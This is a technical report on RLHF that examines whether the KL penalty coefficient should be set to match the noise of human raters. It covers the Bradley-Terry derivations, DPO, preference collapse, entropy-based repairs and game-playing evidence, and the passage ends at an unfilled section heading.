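# Setting the KL coefficient in RLHF by the reliability of human raters

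## How rater noise and the KL penalty enter RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers of large language models still use it, though no longer on its own. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

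Rater noise describes how often people pick the worse of two answers. The KL coefficient, which developers choose, sets how far training may move the model from its starting point in return for a given gain in human approval. Both work like temperatures, since each divides a difference in quality in the RLHF formulas. One might therefore set the KL coefficient equal to the rater noise, so that training follows human comparisons only as far as the raters' reliability warrants. Checking whether this is right takes some algebra.

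### From comparisons to a trained model

Most RLHF on language models follows a pipeline that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues built at OpenAI around GPT-2 and described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and paid raters pick the best. Raters in 2019 saw four answers at a time; pairs are now standard. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that raters tend to prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the "policy", so that its answers earn high scores. In the 2019 work, 5,000 comparisons were enough for simple changes of style.

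The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. If the policy drifts far from the text on which the reward model trained, the scores stop being valid. The penalty also preserves variety. In the style tasks, Ziegler's team asked raters only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a penalty, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

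Raters often disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues judged four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would give 25%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports agreement of about 73% on choices between two answers, where guessing would give 50%, in two later projects, one on summaries and one on following instructions.

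If 100 raters split 70 to 30 in favour of answer 1 over answer 2, the log-odds gap between the answers is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Two raters drawn at random would agree on this pair 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is less than on the average pair in those projects, but not unusual.

### Where the noise term comes from

The usual account of such a split is that each answer has a definite quality, which raters perceive imperfectly. Call that quality the answer's utility, u: how good the answer really is by the standard the raters are trying to apply. A rater perceives u plus a random error and picks whichever answer looks better. The resulting probabilities depend on the distribution of the errors. If each answer's error comes independently from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale s, then

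P(raters prefer answer 1) = sigmoid((u₁ − u₂)/s), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The proof uses t = e^(−v/s), where v is perceived utility. With a Gumbel error, t has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at a constant rate of e^(u/s). The answer that looks better has the smaller t, so the rater picks the answer whose alarm rings first. The probability that alarm 1 rings first is its share of the combined rate, e^(u₁/s) / (e^(u₁/s) + e^(u₂/s)). Dividing top and bottom by e^(u₁/s) gives the sigmoid.

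The rater noise scale s is the raters' temperature. Suppose answer 1 is worth 6.7 and answer 2 is worth 5.0 on a ten-point quality scale, and s is 2 points. The gap of 1.7 divided by 2 is 0.85, and the sigmoid of 0.85 is 0.70, which gives the 70 to 30 split. This is a lot of noise, because a Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28 times its scale, or 2.6 points here. The same two answers would split the raters 60 to 40 if s were 4 points, and 97 to 3 if s were half a point.

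Many papers use the inverse, b = 1/s, and call it the rationality coefficient. Raters choose at random when b = 0 and nearly always choose the better answer when b is large. Boltzmann rationality is the general rule that the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(bu). With two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) traces the model back to Zermelo in 1929. In its older form, the model gives each competitor a positive strength, and a competitor of strength 7 beats one of strength 3 seven times in ten.

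The choice of Gumbel errors is partly a convenience. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that Gaussian errors lead to the Thurstone model instead, and attribute the preference for Bradley-Terry to its better empirical fit and easier mathematics. Their derivation reaches the same Bradley-Terry formula without assuming that individual raters are inconsistent. Each rater has fixed biases, and the randomness comes from which rater gets the question.

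*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a more principled defence of the Boltzmann rule, deriving it as the maximum-entropy description of a person whose choices are good enough on average but not perfect. The rule therefore adds no further assumption about how the person goes wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges the model's practical merits but argues that inferring human values accurately requires a richer account of human rationality. The Gumbel assumption matters a good deal for the comparison with the KL coefficient because it makes the odds of a rater's choice an exponential function of the utility gap, and the trained policy has the same form.

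### What the reward model learns

Developers seldom estimate s. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard practice is to assume a rationality coefficient of 1. The reward model then predicts that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the two answers. It is fitted by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the model assigns high probability to the raters' choices.

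On the 70 to 30 pair, with g for the gap in scores, the average loss is

−0.7 log sigmoid(g) − 0.3 log sigmoid(−g).

Its slope is sigmoid(g) − 0.7, which reaches zero at g = 0.85. The 30 dissenters keep the gap from growing beyond that point. At a gap of 3 the loss would be 0.95, worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip, while at 0.85 it is 0.61. The same holds for every pair. The fit is best where predicted and actual probabilities coincide, so that sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = sigmoid((u₁ − u₂)/s), and since the sigmoid always rises, the two gaps must be equal. Hence

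r = u/s + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in every comparison, leaving utility measured in units of rater noise, called the log-odds reward here. When two answers differ by 1 in this reward, raters prefer the better one at odds of e (about 2.7) to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes that comparisons reveal only the ratio of the utility gap to s. In the example, the gap in r is therefore 0.85 whether the utilities differ by 1.7 points with s = 2 or by 17 points with s = 20.

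All this assumes unlimited data. In practice, as Sun and colleagues point out, raters usually compare a given pair of answers only once. The reward model is trained on that single vote and must estimate the 70 to 30 split from votes on similar pairs, so it may end up with a gap of 0.6 or 1.2. This reward-model error is separate from rater noise. Collecting more comparisons reduces its random part but doesn't make raters agree on a 70 to 30 pair.

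### The policy that maximises reward minus penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes each answer than the reference model does. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, and the sum running over all answers y to a prompt,

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

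It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training looks for the policy that maximises the average reward minus λ × KL(π, π₀), where λ is the KL coefficient. This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the steps:

1. Put reward and penalty under one sum: Σ π(y) [r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))].
2. Divide by −λ, which turns the maximum into a minimum: Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/λ].
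3. Since r/λ is the logarithm of e^(r/λ), move it inside the other logarithm: Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ))].
4. The terms π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) do not add up to 1, so let Z be their total and let q(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ)/Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The expression becomes KL(π, q) − log Z.
5. Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is q itself.

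The optimal policy, in other words, takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/λ), and rescales. For any two answers,

policy odds = reference odds × e^((r₁ − r₂)/λ).

Suppose the reference model gives only answers 1 and 2, each half the time, and let λ be 1. The odds of answer 1 over answer 2 go from 1:1 to 7:3, so the optimal policy gives answer 1 in 70% of cases. If the reward of answer 2 is set to zero, a policy that always gives answer 1 has an expected reward of 0.85 and a KL penalty of 0.69, for a net of 0.15. Staying at fifty-fifty gives a reward of 0.42 with no penalty. The 70% policy has a reward of 0.59 and a penalty of 0.08, for a net of 0.51, and no other mixture does better.

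With λ at 0.5, the share of answer 1 rises to 84%, and with λ at 2, it falls to 60%. As λ goes to zero, the policy gives answer 1 every time, and as λ grows without limit, the policy stays at the reference model. Korbak and colleagues describe the first case as collapse.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for the policy's odds has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the odds after seeing some evidence equal the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the trained policy as an approximation of the posterior. They define a yes-or-no variable for optimality that is "yes" with probability e^(r(y)) given a text y, where the reward is never positive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given optimality is then π₀(y) e^(r(y))/Z, which is the optimal policy at λ = 1.

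If the reference model is four times as likely to give answer 2 as answer 1, and raters prefer answer 1 by 7 to 3, then at λ = 1 the policy's odds for answer 1 are 1/4 × 7/3, or 7 to 12. The policy gives answer 1 in 37% of cases, up from 20%, but still gives the answer that most raters liked less more often. Changing λ changes the weight of the raters' evidence, because e^(r/λ) is e^r raised to the power 1/λ. At λ = 0.5 the evidence counts twice, as if a second, independent group of raters had also split 7 to 3, and at λ = 2 it counts half.

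The Bayesian form does not by itself determine the KL coefficient. One can always absorb the coefficient into the reward and call the result evidence, as Korbak and colleagues do in their derivation. They concede that their view so far offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

### The question, and the two meanings of β

So far the objective has subtracted the KL penalty from the average log-odds reward r. One can also write it in terms of utility, as average u minus κ × KL(π, π₀), where κ is the KL coefficient in utility units. Dividing by s gives average u/s minus (κ/s) × KL(π, π₀), which the same policy maximises. Since u/s equals r apart from the constant, λ = κ/s, or κ = λs. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, obtains the same ratio of KL coefficient to annotator noise.

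In utility units, the formulas for the raters and the policy have the same form. Raters prefer answer 1 at odds of e^((u₁ − u₂)/s), and training multiplies the policy's odds of giving answer 1 rather than answer 2 by e^((u₁ − u₂)/κ). Matching means setting κ equal to s, or equivalently λ equal to 1, and the question is whether to do so. In the example, matching sets κ to 2 points on the ten-point scale, and training then multiplies the policy's odds by 7/3, which are the odds at which raters prefer answer 1.

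The equivalence with λ = 1 holds only if the reward is in log-odds units. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1 before applying coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 in the summary tasks, so those coefficients are not values of λ, and a coefficient of 1 in their setup would not generally have corresponded to λ = 1.

The literature uses β for two different quantities. For Rafailov and colleagues, β is the KL coefficient, and a large value keeps the policy close to the reference model. For Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, β is the rationality coefficient, and a large value means reliable raters. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also uses β in this second sense and examines what value it should have. This report writes κ for the KL coefficient in utility units and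 b for the rationality coefficient. Under matching, κ = 1/b, so more reliable raters call for a smaller KL coefficient, and confusing the two coefficients would reverse this advice.

| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| u | Utility of an answer | Often r |
| s | Rater noise scale | τ in *The Missing Coefficients*; b in Sun and colleagues |
| b | Rationality coefficient, 1/s | β in Horter and colleagues |
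| r | Log-odds reward, u/s plus a constant for each prompt | Often just "reward" |
| λ | KL coefficient, applied to r | β in Rafailov and colleagues and Kruzhilov |
| κ | KL coefficient in utility units, λs | λ in Kruzhilov |

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, combines fitting the reward model and training the policy into one step. Solving the optimal-policy formula for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. When this reward is substituted into the Bradley-Terry model, log Z cancels because it is the same for both answers. The predicted probability that answer 1 wins is then sigmoid(λΔ), where Δ is the change in the log-odds of answer 1 over answer 2 from the reference model to the policy. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, with the same loss as before and no separate reward model. Lambert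 reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons, but that DPO remains widely used because it is simple.

The KL coefficient λ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. For the pair on which raters split 70 to 30, the best fit has λΔ = 0.85, where Δ is the change in the policy's log-odds, so the log-odds move by 0.85 at λ = 1. Rafailov and colleagues used λ = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. At 0.1 the log-odds move by 8.5, which multiplies the policy's odds by about 4,800 in favour of an answer that 30% of raters thought was worse.

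## The case for matching the coefficient to rater noise

The case for matching starts from the idea that a 7 to 3 vote should count as 7 to 3, not as 4,800 to 1. Only λ = 1 does this, and it does so for every pair, whether raters split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

### The policy's odds and the raters' odds

Raters prefer answer 1 at odds of e^(r₁ − r₂), so the factor e^((r₁ − r₂)/λ) in the optimal policy is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. Hence

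policy odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/λ).

At λ = 1 the exponent is 1, and training multiplies the reference odds by the odds at which raters prefer the answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same relation for two answers and uses it to criticise small coefficients. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a policy that starts from even odds and is trained with λ = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

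For the pair on which raters split 70 to 30, the policy's share of answer 1 depends on λ and on where the reference model starts:

| λ | Reference gives answer 1 half the time | Reference gives answer 1 a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

The first column shows the appeal of matching. The policy is as divided as the raters, while smaller coefficients make it more certain than the raters are. This matters even when nobody has strong views. Slocum and colleagues give the example of raters who split 55 to 45 on which of two synonyms reads better. A policy at λ = 0.1 uses the slightly more popular word 88% of the time, and many such choices add up to a recognisable house style. They also imagine a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. At λ = 0.1 the policy tries the first technique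 in 98% of its attempts, so nearly all of them fail if only the second technique works. At λ = 1 a handful of attempts would probably include both.

In the second column, where the reference model starts at 10 to 90, the matched policy gives the answer that most raters prefer only about a fifth of the time, because its odds are 1/9 × 7/3 = 7/27. Lowering λ to 0.28 would raise the share to 70%, but from an even start the same coefficient would give 95%. No single coefficient reproduces the raters' split from both starting points. Setting λ = 1 matches the change in the odds to the raters' split, but the final odds still depend on the reference model.

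### Picking one answer from a very large menu

A second argument, from work on image generators, gives λ = 1 without anyone having to choose a coefficient. Midjourney shows a user four images for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in data sets used to train later generators. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out how this kind of selection changes a model, and their result applies equally to raters choosing among written answers.

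Suppose the reference model writes n answers independently and a rater picks one with probability proportional to e^r. This is the Boltzmann rule for n options, and it follows from Gumbel errors just as the two-option rule did. The distribution of the picked answer then follows in four steps:

1. If answer y is on the menu, the rater picks it with probability e^(r(y)) divided by the sum of e^r over the whole menu.
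2. Any of the n places on the menu may hold y. The probability that the rater ends up with y is therefore π₀(y) times the average of n e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + the sum of e^r over the other n − 1 answers).
3. Dividing top and bottom by n turns the denominator into the average of e^r over the menu. As the menu grows, this average settles down to the reference model's own average of e^r, which is the constant Z from the optimal-policy formula.
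4. In the limit, the rater picks y with probability π₀(y) e^(r(y))/Z, which is the optimal policy at λ = 1.

A model trained at λ = 1 therefore answers as its raters would if they chose from a very large sample of the reference model's answers, with their usual amount of noise. In utility units, raters with noise scale s produce a policy with κ = s. Noisier raters choose more randomly, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. This is the best argument for matching because it gives a reason to prefer one coefficient over another, which Korbak and colleagues found missing from the Bayesian interpretation.

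It also gives a meaning to other values of the coefficient λ. Suppose a developer trains a new model on the picks, has it write a new menu, and asks raters to pick again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^r, so after k rounds they are proportional to π₀(y) e^(k r(y)), which is the optimal policy at λ = 1/k. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore corresponds to two rounds, and 0.1 to ten. A coefficient of 0.1 also corresponds to a single pick by hypothetical raters with a tenth of the real raters' noise. A developer who uses 0.1 with a well-calibrated reward is treating preferences as much firmer than the comparisons show.

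Ferbach and colleagues prove that as the number of rounds goes to infinity, the average of e^r rises to its maximum and its variance falls to zero, so only the top-scoring answers remain. Repeated picking removes the minority view on each pair. Whether that makes ten rounds worse than one depends on whether the minority has made a mistake or has different tastes. The menu argument makes λ = 1 the right choice only if the aim is a policy that chooses as the raters do.

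The rater's picks get closer to the optimal policy as the number of sampled answers grows. For the 70 to 30 pair and an even reference model, a rater who picks from two sampled answers ends up with answer 1 in 60% of cases. The figure is 65% with four answers and 68% with ten, and it approaches 70% as more are added. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same procedure with a reward model in place of the rater, picking each answer with probability proportional to e^(r/λ). The KL divergence between the optimal policy and the actual picks shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 by this bound takes 28 answers at λ = 1 and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1, because a small coefficient concentrates the policy on the very best answers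 and the sample has to be large enough to contain them.

### What a single comparison is worth

Raters in RLHF usually compare two answers, and a choice between two can't move a model very far. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) derives what happens when a developer samples pairs of answers from a model and trains it to imitate the winners. An answer's new probability is its old probability times twice its average chance of beating another answer from the same model. Since that chance is at most 1, one round of training can at most double an answer's probability. Ferbach and colleagues show more generally that choosing among n answers can multiply an answer's probability by at most n.

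The matched policy has no such ceiling. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and raters prefer it to every other answer at odds of 99 to 1, then at λ = 1 the policy's odds of giving it are 1/99 × 99 = 1, so it gives the answer half the time. Training on the winners of single pairs would raise the answer's share from 1% to just under 2%, because 98% of the pairs would not include it.

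The exponential form is therefore not literally the evidence from one comparison. The reward model learns odds from pairs of answers, and λ = 1 extrapolates them to a menu that no rater ever saw. The extrapolation relies on Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The rater in the menu argument is an idealisation, because real people choosing among thousands of answers would skim and get tired, and ten near-copies of one good answer might split its votes instead of adding to them.

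Training a policy to imitate the winners of rated pairs moves it less than λ = 1 does. Zhang and Ranganath show that a model trained this way beats the original with probability 0.5 plus twice the variance, across the original model's answers, of each answer's average chance of winning. For the 70 to 30 pair and an even start, that is 52%, compared with 54% for the matched policy and 60% for a policy that always gives answer 1. Even if raters never erred and no two answers tied, imitating the winners would yield a win rate of only two-thirds.

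Some recent work aims at this gentler target. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) defines "true human preference" as the distribution of the answers that annotators preferred and trains the policy towards it. When both answers in every pair come from the reference model, this is the distribution Zhang and Ranganath describe, and in the running example it would give answer 1 a share of 60% rather than 70%.

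### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the argument that a policy should reproduce the proportions in which people prefer things. One of their examples is a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. Whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80 matters to the chain, and a model that always picks the majority's favourite would hide the difference between a large majority and a narrow one.

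They call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each answer y with probability e^(r(y)) divided by the sum of e^r over all possible answers. This is the λ = 1 policy without the reference model. They want it only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. This restriction is sensible because a preference-matching model would give a wrong answer to an arithmetic question as often as raters would choose it.

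Standard RLHF hits this target only if λ = 1 and the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability. As the table above suggests, lowering λ exaggerates the majority preference, and an uneven reference model shifts the result even at λ = 1. Xiao and colleagues focus mostly on the second problem, because it remains even when the reward model is perfect. If the reference model almost never gives an answer, the policy will almost never give it either, unless raters overwhelmingly prefer it. If the reference probability is zero, the policy's is zero at any coefficient. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that training with a KL penalty only reweights answers that the base model already supports.

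Xiao and colleagues call this extreme "preference collapse". They attribute it to the reference model inside the KL penalty, whereas *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes it to removing the penalty. RLHF can make a model's output markedly less diverse even with the penalty in place, according to several studies cited in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025).

To see whether real reference models are uneven enough to matter, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two fairly small open models. The reference model's probability for one answer relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so if each token has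 a probability of about a half, ten extra tokens make an answer about a thousand times less likely.

Some of this unevenness comes from comparing exact wordings. People care whether a model recommends tea or coffee, and there are many ways to recommend either. If all the wordings of a recommendation earn the same reward, the odds identity also holds for their total probabilities, and a long answer's low probability is offset by the larger number of similar long answers. The reference model may then favor one drink over the other much less than it favors one particular paragraph over another. Some bias remains, but the pairwise figures overstate it.

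### The entropy regularizer and its repair

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would produce a preference-matching policy exactly. Let R(π) be a bonus for an answer that the policy gives with probability π, and let training maximise the sum of π × (r + R(π)) over all answers. At the maximum, r + R + πR′ must be the same for every answer, where R′ is the derivative of R. In a preference-matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Combining the two gives

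R + πR′ = −log π + a constant.

The left side is the derivative of πR, and integrating both sides gives R = −log π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. So the objective becomes average reward plus entropy, where the entropy must have a weight of exactly 1. Mathematically, this is the usual KL penalty at λ = 1, with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model.

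The method failed on text. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,300, against about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so its output was close to noise. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48 for standard RLHF, but one of its sample answers is just the word "thank" repeated. The likely reason is the number of possible answers. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading probability over these strings, and the reward model, which was not trained on them, may not score them low enough to prevent this.

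The reference model is the source of the bias, but it is also the only part of the objective that separates language from gibberish. Xiao and colleagues propose using it only for that separation. If the reference probability of an answer is above a threshold, the entropy term applies and the exact reference probability no longer matters. Below the threshold, the ordinary KL penalty applies. They prove that a version of this objective gives a preference-matching policy among the answers that pass the threshold.

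The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These are puzzling as thresholds for whole answers, because a reference model would almost never give a hundred-token answer a probability as high as 0.1. The threshold presumably applies to one token at a time, as the KL penalty does in practice, in which case the theorem about whole answers does not directly cover the method tested.

### How close the repaired method comes

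The experiments used 112,000 training examples from a public dataset of conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. One fifth went to supervised training, two fifths to the reward model and two fifths to reinforcement learning. To score a trained model, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each test prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's preference. The preference-matching divergence is the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over prompts, and is zero when they match perfectly.

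They report that the repaired method cut the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, improvements of 29% and 41%. The two results come from different coefficients:

| | Llama-2-7B, λ = 1 | OPT-1.3B, λ = 1 | OPT-1.3B, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Divergence, repaired method | 1.57 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Mean answer length, standard to repaired | 108 to 254 | 89 to 241 | 110 to 229 |
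| Entropy, standard to repaired | 1.05 to 0.79 | 1.84 to 1.57 | 1.85 to 1.71 |

The 41% improvement at λ = 0.1 is weaker support for matching than it looks. Under the paper's definitions, the reward model's preference at that setting uses the reward divided by 0.1, so the policy came closer to the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. At λ = 1, where the target is the raters' odds themselves, the improvement on OPT-1.3B was about 24%.

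A divergence of 1.57 is also large. On a pair of answers that the reward model splits 70 to 30, a policy that ignored the reward and gave each answer equally often would score 0.09, and the worst possible policy, which always gives the less popular answer, would score 1.20. An average of 1.57 means that on many pairs the repaired policy still strongly favoured one exact wording over another, often the wrong one. The answers also more than doubled in length, and entropy fell, which is odd for a method built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on answers the reference model already finds likely.

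At λ = 1, the standard baseline policy barely moved from its reference model, ending with a KL divergence of 0.01 on Llama-2-7B and 0.00 on OPT-1.3B. A matched coefficient on a standard KL penalty may therefore leave a developer with a model very close to the one they started from, at least with reward models of this size.

Xiao and colleagues also concede that λ = 1 is correct only if the reward model is correct. Because λ rescales the reward, adjusting it can correct a reward that is on the wrong scale. Reward models often overfit their training comparisons. If overfitting raised the fitted gap on the 70 to 30 pair from 0.85 to 1.2, a coefficient of about 1.4 would restore the correct odds, while λ = 1 would exaggerate them.

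### Separate weights for variety and for the reference model

Slocum and colleagues found a less drastic way to loosen the reference model's hold. The KL penalty is the sum of two parts: minus the policy's entropy, and the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π₀ over the policy's answers. The first part rewards variety and the second rewards answers that the reference model finds likely. A single coefficient λ weights both. If the entropy has weight a and the cross-entropy has weight c, the optimum becomes

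policy odds = (reference odds)^(c/a) × (raters' odds)^(1/a).

With a = 1, the raters' odds count exactly once, as matching requires, and c separately controls the influence of the reference model. Setting c = 1 gives standard RLHF at λ = 1, and setting c = 0 gives the pure entropy regularizer that produced gibberish. In the example with the 10 to 90 reference model, a = 1 and c = 0.1 give answer 1 a share of 65%, which is much closer to the raters' 70% than the 21% under standard RLHF at λ = 1. The reference model still has some influence, which reduces the chance of nonsense.

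Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, another small open model, with the same kind of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It gave more varied answers than DPO, with less loss of quality than raising DPO's sampling temperature caused. The best results came from values of a between the usual small coefficient and full matching (a = 1), and quality declined as a approached 1. They suggest that noise in the comparisons may be one reason, since raters disagree on 37% of pairs in that data set and much of the disagreement may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority view somewhat filters out mistakes, as a majority vote does. This is the most direct test of matching on language models described here so far, and the results were somewhat against full matching, at least when success is measured by answer quality.

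Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, pursue proportionality differently. They use the pairwise comparisons to infer what share of the evaluators could hold each preference, and build a policy that reflects those shares. Their method also has a parameter that moves the policy smoothly from proportional representation towards the answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head vote, so the developer still has to decide how far to side with the majority.

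### KL coefficients that describe human players

Research on board games is a rare case where KL coefficients have been compared with human choices. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes programs that search for good moves, with a KL penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate people. Replacing the imitation model with a uniform distribution gives quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of imperfect players in which the probability of a move falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with the KL coefficient as the noise scale.

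In chess, a setting of 5 for the pull towards the imitation model best predicted the moves of players rated around 1100 and 1500, and a setting of 2 best predicted those of players rated around 1900. This fits the case for matching, which calls for a weaker pull when people choose more reliably, as stronger players do. In Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, Jacob and colleagues tried several coefficients without formally fitting one. A coefficient of 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did, and 0.001 played better. These numbers are in units of game score, so they are not values of λ.

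Diplodocus, the program in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), models the players with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves at 0.0001. Two versions finished first and third in a tournament with 62 people. The best coefficient for winning was different from the one that best describes how people choose. However, Diplodocus had learned the value of each position from self-play, whereas an RLHF policy has only a reward model fitted to the raters' own choices.

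## The view that rater noise is already counted in the reward

One objection to setting the KL coefficient by the raters' reliability is that the reward already accounts for rater noise. Noisier raters split their votes more evenly, so the reward model learns smaller gaps between responses and the policy moves less from the reference model. On this view, raising the coefficient as well corrects for the same noise twice.

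### Counting the same noise twice

Suppose the two answers in the running example stay 1.7 points apart, but the raters get tired and their noise scale s doubles from 2 to 4 points. The gap in log-odds reward halves from 0.85 to 0.42, and the share of raters' choices that go to answer 1 falls from 70% to 60%. If λ stays at 1, a policy that starts with both answers equally likely makes the same shift, from 70% to 60%. If the developer also doubles λ because the raters have become less reliable, the policy's share falls to 55%, which is closer to an even split than the tired raters' choices.

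*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives similar arithmetic for simulated raters. Doubling their temperature has the same effect as halving the difference in quality between every pair of options. The odds of a correct choice fall to their square root, so raters who chose correctly 90% of the time (9 to 1) now do so 75% of the time (3 to 1). Doubling λ as well takes the square root again, and the policy gives the better answer 63% of the time.

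In utility units, the KL coefficient is κ = λs. When s doubles, κ therefore doubles if λ stays fixed and quadruples if λ doubles too.

Matching gives the same advice as this objection, because setting κ = s keeps λ at 1 whoever the raters are. The objection counts instead against raising λ when raters are noisier, a rule that is easy to reach by hearing that noisy raters call for a larger coefficient and applying this to λ instead of κ. The objection also gives no reason to prefer λ = 1 to any other constant. If a developer always uses λ = 0.1, the policy gives answer 1 in 99.98% of cases when raters split 70 to 30, and in 98.6% when they split 60 to 40. The policy does respond to the noise, but it still favors answer 1 far more strongly than the raters do.

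One can even argue for lowering λ when raters get noisier. Suppose the KL penalty stands for a real harm, such as less coherent text, and the developer counts each unit of KL as a loss of 2 quality points. That harm doesn't depend on how tired the raters are, so κ should stay at 2, and λ has to fall to 0.5 to compensate for the shrinkage in the reward.

| When s doubles from 2 to 4, the developer | λ | κ | Policy's share of answer 1 |
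|---|---|---|---|
| (before the change) | 1 | 2 | 70% |
| leaves λ alone | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| doubles λ | 2 | 8 | 55% |
| leaves κ alone | 0.5 | 2 | 70% |

The last row makes sense if comparisons are plentiful and the developer cares only about quality. Tired raters reveal the same ordering of answers as fresh ones, but it takes more votes. Leaving λ unchanged makes sense if the policy should reflect how divided the raters are. Doubling λ fits neither aim, though a developer with few comparisons might still do it because noisy votes also make the reward model less accurate.

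### What comparisons leave open

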